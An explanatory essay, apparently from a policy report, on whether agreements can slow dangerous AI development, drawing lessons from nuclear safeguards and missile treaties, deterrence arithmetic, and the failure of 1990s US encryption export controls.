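# Can regulation slow dangerous AI development? Lessons from nuclear arms control and from technologies that are cheap to copy

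## What makes a technology possible to police?

Governments have long tried to restrict technologies they feared. Popes banned the crossbow. Between 1868 and 1936 European powers signed rules on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft and submarines, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles. Some of these limits lasted for decades, and others broke down in wartime. Some people now want to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) because they worry that it will help someone design a pathogen or attack computer networks, or that a very capable system will pursue goals nobody intended.

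Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the weapons they build, hold, test or use. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from actors who do not yet have it. In the AI debate, people also discuss slowdown agreements, in which companies or states agree to advance AI capability more slowly than they could. A pause is a slowdown in which the advance stops for a time. Whether any such rule can hold depends partly on politics and partly on what the technology takes to make, who can make it, and how much an outsider can see.

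### Three targets

A rule can restrict the development of a more powerful capability, the spread of an existing one, or its harmful use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts past agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the technology from countries without nuclear weapons. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions don't restrict the technology, but they forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons. Missile treaties such as New START allowed production but limited the numbers. Other rules, such as the 1907 Hague rule against bombing undefended cities, covered only conduct in war.

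The choice of target matters because a technology can be easy to police at one point and hopeless to police at another. The states that regulated submarines and gas shells never tried to stop the spread of the combustion engine or of chemistry. With AI, the targets differ even more in how hard they are to police, because of how developers make and run models.

### How developers make and run a model

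A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Building one takes data, algorithms and compute (computing work and the hardware that does it). The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, chips run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, compare its output with the right answer (such as the next word of a sentence) and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Later rounds of training shape the model's behaviour and usually need much less compute.

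The chips are specialised processors descended from ones made for computer graphics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described AI supercomputers that contained tens of thousands of chips and used dozens of megawatts. The buildings that housed them could cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in a question and produces an answer, while its weights stay fixed. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of customers takes many copies, which together use more computing than training does. Older industry estimates put inference at 80 or 90 per cent of the AI workload. A regulator who watches data centres can therefore see a big commercial service but will miss a single copy running in a back room.

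Weights are also a file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, adapt it cheaply to a new purpose and pass it on. Some developers publish the file, and nobody can withdraw these open-weight models afterwards. Other weights are leaked. In 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model to which Meta had tried to limit access, appeared on the message board 4chan. A rival without the file can still train its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This method, called distillation, reproduces some of the stronger model's ability at lower cost.

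Whether AI can be regulated therefore depends on which part of it a regulator targets. Building stronger models is the easiest part to regulate. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is well suited to regulation: large clusters are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, chips and their speed are easy to count, and very few companies make them. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines that only ASML builds.

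Controls on a technology's spread work until the first copy gets out, after which they mostly fail. Even without a leak, they may delay the spread only briefly. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months.

Most product regulation targets harmful use, through bans on unsafe goods and liability for damage. Sastry and colleagues doubt that this can be enough for the gravest risks from AI. Nobody can find every running copy of a model. Even limited use may do great damage, because a user needs to get a working pathogen design from a model only once. Some dangers could also arise within the developer's company before any release. Their argument concerns extreme harms, though. Ordinary law can reach a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, because regulators can find the bank and revoke its licence.

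The line between building an AI model and running it is less clear than it used to be. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models, which spend more compute on each question, can gain new abilities without a new training run. A rule that covers only training will miss those gains.

### When states accept limits

A technology that regulators could police may still go unregulated because nobody powerful wants to give it up. The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre give the fullest treatment of this for AI in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article that condenses their earlier survey. They argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible.

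The desirability of a limit depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate killing and the power to destabilise. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs because, on this account, nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to their owners. Once states accept a limit, fear of retaliation in kind keeps them to it. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Whether a limit was legally binding seems to have mattered little.

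Feasibility depends on four things: clarity about what the rule forbids, states' ability to comply, their ability to verify that others comply, and the number of countries that must agree. An unclear rule can leave loopholes. The rules in force before 1914 covered gas from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking their literal terms. Compliance can also fail by accident. Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

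The two analysts base this on a reading of cases. They did not test statistically which factor matters most, and some cases don't fit. The American-Soviet missile treaties had very complicated rules but worked for years, which the analysts attribute to having only two parties and to limits that applied in peacetime. They also address a narrower question than a slowdown agreement would raise, namely whether states might give up particular military uses of AI. They think some narrow bans are possible but a general one is unworkable. A slowdown agreement would have to restrict products that companies sell to the public.

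### Six properties

Six properties are the most useful for comparing AI with nuclear weapons, hacking tools and biology: how many actors have the capability, whether there is a chokepoint, how visible the technology is from outside, how easily peaceful use can be separated from harmful use, how long it takes for a breach to lead to harm, and how much a party gives up by complying.

Visibility and the number of actors come directly from Lamberth and Scharre's feasibility test. Separability is a more precise version of their requirement for clarity, and the cost of compliance broadens their idea of military value to include lost revenue and exposed secrets. They discuss chokepoints and time in relation to chips and software, but not as general criteria.

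Agreements are easier to reach when few actors are involved, but a chokepoint can partly compensate when there are many. A chokepoint is a scarce, necessary input made by few suppliers, so a government that cannot watch everyone who might build the technology can watch the suppliers instead. The United States did this in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Lamberth and Scharre observe that such a control can work despite some leakage, because a frontier developer needs more chips than small-scale smuggling can supply. But controls can weaken over time, because customers who lose their supply have strong reason to develop another, and suppliers have reason to redesign their equipment so that the controls no longer apply.

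A technology is easier to police when inspectors can both see it and tell its permitted uses from its forbidden ones. A missile silo is large, stays put and has no civilian purpose, so a satellite photograph shows most of what inspectors need to know. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and a photograph doesn't show which. An AI training cluster is conspicuous, but as Daley notes, the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Nuclear safeguards deal with a similar overlap by letting inspectors into civilian plants to check for diversion to weapons. Software inspections go out of date quickly, because if a permitted system differs from a forbidden one only in its code, the owner can change the code after the inspectors leave.

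Detecting a breach is useful only if the response window, the time between detection and the breach becoming decisive, is long enough to act in. A country that finds a rival halfway through building a plant can protest, impose sanctions or start building its own. It can do very little about a file that someone has already copied to a dozen countries.

A state that lets a rival check its compliance may also reveal other information. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself. Daley argues that the monitor could also learn from the answers how fast the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Concern about spying also prevented a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington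 asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept and how much spying to risk. The treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests, which were the kind that required inspectors to verify.

### When the risk of detection deters

Some of these properties help determine the expected punishment for breaking a rule, which is the probability of punishment times its size. Economists first worked out this calculation for ordinary crime. Building on work by Gary Becker, Stigler (1974) observes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that complete enforcement costs too much, so the state must rely on expected punishment. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters an offender as much as a certain loss of $100.

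For an agreement between rivals, the condition for deterrence is

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the others detect the breach in time to act, L is what the cheater then loses compared with getting away with it, and G is the gain from successful cheating over keeping the agreement.

Suppose a state would gain 30 units of whatever it values from a secret training run, and would lose 100 if the run were exposed in time. If the chance of timely detection is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 40, so a state that weighs the loss against the gain will comply. At 25 per cent, the expected loss is only 25 and the state will cheat. The break-even point is 30 per cent, so detection can deter cheating while being far from certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar figure, about 32 per cent, from a model of an AI pause with invented payoffs. However, a state that ignores this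 calculation and cheats anyway has a 60 per cent chance of success if the chance of detection is 40 per cent.

L depends on how the other parties respond when they discover a violation. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who does not expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. It distinguished four responses: the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. Restoration alone hurts only a party that valued the agreement. A state that placed no value on the agreement loses only what it gained by cheating, so L equals G, and only certain detection would be enough to deter it.

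False alarms weaken deterrence too. Stigler noted that convicting the innocent encourages crime, because it reduces the advantage of obeying the law. Suppose the loss of 100 in the example consists of the forfeited gain of 30 and penalties of 70. Cheating has an expected value of 30 minus 40, or minus 10. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state one time in five and impose the same penalties, compliance has an expected value of minus 14, which is worse than cheating.

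The calculation changes if the single rival is replaced by 5,000 small groups, each able to misuse a model that anyone can download. The authorities do not know who they are, and the chance of stopping any one of them in time is perhaps 2 per cent. The expected loss falls to 2. To deter a gain of 30, the penalty would have to exceed 1,500, and many of these groups have far less than that to lose. Nor can the law threaten the maximum penalty for every offence. Stigler pointed out that if a minor assault and a murder both carry the death penalty, an assailant faces no extra penalty for murder. Even if the threat deterred 999 groups in every thousand, five would remain. Five offenders would be tolerable if the crime were shoplifting, but may not be if it involved a pathogen.

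Late detection can make the expected loss from cheating smaller than the gain, even with one known rival and excellent intelligence. Suppose the others discover 90 per cent of secret training runs, but only 10 per cent before the model is finished and copied. A cheater caught in time still loses 100, which adds 10 to the expected loss. A cheater caught late loses only 20, because it already has the model and can withstand the protests, and the 80 per cent chance of this adds 16. The total expected loss of 26 is less than the gain of 30. In Daley's view, monitoring therefore has to run continuously during training, when the chips and power supply already provide evidence but the model does not yet exist.

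## Why did treaties work for nuclear weapons, and how well?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, eight decades after the first test. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 countries having them in the 1970s. Treaties are part of the reason the number stayed lower, and people who want limits on AI often cite them as a model. But nuclear weapons were unusually easy to control, and alliances and threats also did much to limit their spread.

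### The material is the hard part

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms in a chain reaction. Nearly every bomb uses plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are called fissile materials. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in a thousand are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Most plants now do this with thousands of gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. Each one raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel to extract it.

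Most of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, went into making these materials. The project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Over 80 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

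A main reason inspectors concentrate on fissile material (uranium and plutonium) is that acquiring it is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Both materials are also rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track than most other industrial materials.

Civilian nuclear power complicates arms control because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make reactor fuel that is 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. Removing roughly 167 more produces weapons-grade uranium, which is 90 per cent uranium-235. By this count, a country that has made reactor fuel has already done more than four-fifths of the work, although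 the calculation is simplified and ignores the uranium-235 lost during enrichment. This is why nuclear experts worry about breakout, in which a country that has been complying with a treaty moves quickly, openly or in secret, to acquire a forbidden capability.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of nuclear technology. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous step, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed because neither government would take the first risk, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb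 in August 1949.

### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Under the weaker system that eventually followed, states kept their own plants and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in the country.

A state first declares how much nuclear material it holds and where, and describes the layout of each plant. According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA asks for preliminary information about a new plant as soon as the state decides to build it. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building during and after construction, because an extra pipe or room could make cheating easier.

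Plant operators then keep accounts of what enters each area of the plant, what leaves and what should remain. Inspectors check the accounts against the material itself by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, taking radiation readings and sending samples to a laboratory. They only need to measure a sample of the material. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans and the operator has taken a little material from 50 of them. An inspector who carefully measures 45 cans chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50. If the operator has instead emptied five cans, the same sample has only a 20 per cent chance of including one. But an empty can is easy to recognise, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks on a much larger number. Baker reports that the agency aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

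Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody opened the store, the last count still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to find and measure the material again.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. An older IAEA glossary defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between the diversion of that amount and its discovery. The table combines the agency's estimates with Baker's figures for the usual inspection intervals.

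| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

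These goals leave little margin. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making bomb parts before the next one. The agency's estimates are conservative in assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else in the bomb, but Baker cites critics who think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of a significant quantity. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Baker also cites critics who say modern centrifuges have made the timetable obsolete. The agency has added random and short-notice visits, partly to deal with these problems.

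If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain and may count again. If it still cannot verify that the state is complying, its board can report the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can do little more than withdraw technical assistance, so governments have to impose any serious punishment.

Safeguards have a very good record at declared plants. Baker finds no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency spent around $150 million on verification in 2022, far less than a frontier AI data centre costs.

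### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

States that wanted a bomb built other plants instead of taking material from the ones inspectors were watching. Iraq was a treaty member and had IAEA inspectors in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had come close to making a weapon and had done some of the work in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting.

Baker collects experts' explanations for why the negotiators of the standard agreement left this gap in the safeguards. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also thought that few countries could master the whole fuel cycle, that no government would let inspectors roam freely, and that the agency had no good way of finding hidden sites. Some of this was true around 1970 but not later. By then each state had its own agreement, and the agency could extend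 its powers only by asking each one to accept a new text.

The new text, the Additional Protocol of 1997, requires states that sign it to also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, research that uses no nuclear material, and all the buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces with a cloth, since work with uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can detect years later. In Iran, samples taken this way revealed processed uranium at three places where the government had declared none.

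Inspectors still have to know where to take samples. Baker concludes that the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services to find suspicious sites, because it has no comparable method of its own. It can then confirm or refute a tip with an authority that a rival's spies lack, but it can be slow to do so. In 2021 it was still checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

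Baker counts no major failure of safeguards that included the protocol. But the protocol has faced few tests, and states choose whether to accept it. A government planning a secret enrichment plant has reason to refuse the protocol, or to stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of bombs, so their treaties limited the missiles, submarines and bombers that would deliver them, rather than the bomb material. The first agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972. The Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared spying, so each side had to watch the other with its own satellites. Both promised not to jam the satellites or hide missiles from them.

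The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, because satellites could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads its missile carried. This pushed the competition into warheads, which were harder to count. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile, and over the decade they added thousands of warheads to their arsenals without breaking the agreement.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspection, after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev dropped his country's old objection to it. The treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to police than a limit on numbers, because a single missile proves a violation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how some thirty American inspectors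 lived for thirteen years next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The inspectors never went inside, but they measured any outgoing load big enough to contain a banned missile and X-rayed it if necessary. Baker notes that a later treaty, New START, did not include this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

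The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each side gave the other a regularly updated list of the missiles and bombers at each base, and inspectors visited a limited number of bases each year to check the list. This detail made lying risky, because a single visit could expose a false figure for one base. If each side had reported only a national total, inspectors would have had to visit every base to disprove it.

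Under START, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. New START replaced this with a direct count. Inspectors looked at the front of a missile, where soft covers hid the shape of the warheads but not their number, so the inspections revealed very little about the design.

Across these three treaties, Baker finds only one accusation of a serious secret violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Otherwise neither side seems to have tried to hide a large illegal force, so nobody knows for certain whether the inspectors would have caught one. Inspections didn't have to be perfect, because each side had thousands of warheads. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have won a war, and a cheater would have needed years to build enough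 to matter. An AI agreement might not have that margin for error if a single secret training run could put one party far ahead.

### How far does cost explain the success?

The price of a bomb is not the main obstacle to having one. Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons despite being poor. Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden could have paid for them decades ago but have none. Japan even owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for about 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure, though most of it is stored in Britain and France.

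Enrichment has also become cheaper. The main wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge was one of the largest buildings in the world and used enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant that can produce a bomb's worth of uranium a year fits in a warehouse or, as at Fordow in Iran, inside a mountain. Yet the number of nuclear states rose slowly after centrifuges spread, which suggests that cost and size were not the main barriers.

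Cost does explain why no terrorist group is known to have made fissile material, and why programmes take years and leave traces in trade records and satellite photographs. This limited the possible builders to a few dozen governments that could be located and had something to lose. Most of those governments held back for largely political reasons, which can be read as changes to the gain and the loss in the deterrence condition.

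Security guarantees reduced what countries stood to gain from nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, but cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure. Taiwan shut down its programme in 1988 under similar pressure. The Soviet Union controlled its own allies closely and took back the used fuel from reactors it had supplied.

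Sanctions and military force increased what states stood to lose by seeking nuclear weapons. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiating table before its 2015 agreement, though they did not stop North Korea. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq responded with a larger secret effort to enrich uranium, the programme that inspectors later missed.

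The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered a bargain. States without nuclear weapons would not acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Members also gained some assurance that their neighbours would stay free of nuclear weapons. A commercial worry nearly got in the way, because several countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Baker reports that the nuclear powers eased this worry by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

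The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because the states most willing to sign were often those least interested in a bomb. But Baker cites a count of seven members that pursued nuclear weapons after joining: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None obtained one while still a member.

The essay *Who watches the watchers* calls the treaty one of the most lopsided bargains of the last century because it required inspections in countries without the bomb but exempted the arsenals of countries with it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five recognised powers still accept safeguards only on selected facilities under voluntary offers, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept them for specific items. The essay argues that excluded states learn from such a regime that they should acquire the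 bomb, and gives India as its example. India did reject the treaty as discriminatory, but it had also lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later, so resentment of the treaty can hardly be the whole explanation.

### Know-how that doesn't travel on paper

Another obstacle is the skill needed to build bombs. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) and concluded that much of what designers know is never written down. Newcomers learn to judge whether a computer model can be trusted, for example, by working for years beside people who have compared such models with real tests. The skill could therefore fade if a generation of designers retired without successors, and nuclear weapons might to some extent be "uninvented".

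MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed to later bomb programmes. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet both countries took longer than the Americans to reach a first test. This comparison suggests that skill mattered, but it cannot isolate its effect, because both countries also had to build reactors and find enough uranium.

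An American experiment in the 1960s provides contrary evidence. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from published information. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. But they never had to machine plutonium or assemble anything. Taken together, the evidence suggests that an outsider can work out the physics of a simple bomb but will struggle with the manufacturing. AI differs because a copied set of model weights already contains the model's skill, so the person who copies it needs to learn very little.

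### When control failed

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got round the chokepoint by selling the equipment that makes the material. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served the enrichment company Urenco, and he took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuges, parts and plans to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It also supplied Libya with drawings of a bomb. The network ordered components from ordinary workshops in several countries, which made each order look harmless. Western intelligence services eventually penetrated it. In October 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its programme.

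Khan's sales showed that nuclear designs leak too, and that export controls on whole machines do little to stop someone who buys the parts separately. But building a bomb from a leaked design takes longer than running a leaked computer program. After years of purchases, Libya had only a few centrifuges working, and many parts were still in their boxes.

In North Korea, the inspectors did their job. The country joined the treaty in 1985, and when it finally admitted inspectors in 1992, they found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It froze plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had 14 years' warning, but they could not agree on a response that was strong enough to stop the programme and safe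 enough to use against a country with artillery in range of Seoul and China as its protector.

### How rare verification is

Most arms agreements never had anything like the IAEA or the START inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses data on 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It finds that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight at all. Others rely on consultation or on reports that nobody checks. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, identifies 31 agreements with real verification, about a quarter of the total. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 in the same database, so the line between real verification and weaker oversight is a little unclear.

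Chennery and colleagues find that the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 bilateral verification mechanisms. Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy with more parties, and about half of multilateral mechanisms use an international body instead. Such a body can sound more impartial than a rival, but it may still depend on a government willing to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand a special inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator.

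Treaties on more dangerous weapons tend to have stricter checks, but there are many exceptions. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores treaties from 0 to 100, based on such things as how many checks a treaty has, how much inspectors may see and whether a state can refuse them. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. START scored highest with 59, followed by New START with 57, the INF Treaty with 54 and the 2015 Iran agreement with 49. The ban on biological weapons, which are hardly less dangerous, scored 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but the gap between the biological weapons ban and these nuclear agreements is too large to depend on small changes to the weights.

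One explanation for the high scores is that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to insist on inspecting each other. This fits the bilateral treaties but not the Iran agreement, in which six powers negotiated with one heavily sanctioned country and only Iran was inspected. Strong verification seems possible either between equals or where one side has enough leverage to demand it. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be closer to equals.

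States also agreed to strict verification for only a short period. Wan, Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

### The state of the regime in 2026

No treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. Russia had already withdrawn from the treaty's inspections and consultations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the lack of a replacement on the war in Ukraine and on American worries about whether a force sized to match Russia's would be enough now that China is expanding its own. In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, even after its chair had cut the draft down to the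 most basic principles.

Iran is the most urgent case. The 2015 agreement limited its enrichment so that it would have needed about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, by American estimates. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants, Iran had about 440 kg of this material. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Uranium at 60 per cent is more than 99 per cent of the way to weapons grade by the count of atoms used above.

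The bombs damaged the plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites and had not been able to verify the 440 kg for almost a year. A second round of American and Israeli strikes had begun in February. Later in June the two sides signed an outline agreement to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency expected to return. Inspectors have since got into the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, but not into the bombed sites. In September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council.

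*Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) found no verified evidence in mid-November that Iran had used the gap to advance towards a weapon, but nobody outside the country can rule it out. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.

Iran says it will not discuss the return of inspectors while it is under threat of attack. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that it also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Its diplomats argue that they have no assurance that attackers will not use what the inspectors learn, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). This argument is convenient for a government with something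 to hide, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany reject it. They reply that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, and that the agency sees no technical obstacle to resuming inspections. But Iran has been bombed in two successive years, and an inspector's report on where the uranium is would also help an attacker choose targets.

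## Why do controls on encryption and hacking tools leak?

Inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but they can still search for it because it has to be somewhere. With software, they have nothing comparable to search for. Anyone who has a program can copy it perfectly in seconds and send the copy abroad while keeping the original, without rare material or a special plant. Governments have still tried for decades to control encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and tools for breaking into computers and phones.

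### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Until the 1970s, almost no one but armies and spy agencies had strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. A year later three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned it into a working system. The American government could no longer keep the mathematics secret, but it could still regulate products. It classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad.

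Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), who openly support strong encryption, describe the US export rules in *Doomed to Repeat History?*. The rules depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. In 1994 the government usually refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary computers, which tried some 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 11 hours, trying every 56-bit key takes 82 years, and trying every 128-bit key takes far longer than the universe has existed. The 40-bit limit therefore left foreign customers with encryption that kept out casual snoopers but not the National Security Agency (NSA),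 which intercepts foreign communications for the United States.

Free encryption software spread abroad almost at once despite the export rules. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail and files. People uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had it too. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing the same code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe took advantage of this by scanning the printed code of a new version of PGP and rebuilding the program from it.

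The government also tried to influence which encryption Americans used domestically. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong, secret method designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to police who had legal authority to listen. The chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that the government's bulk purchases would make it the standard. Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Critics pointed out that a criminal would buy something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while evading police access, and the plan collapsed. Later schemes, in which private companies would have held the keys, also failed.

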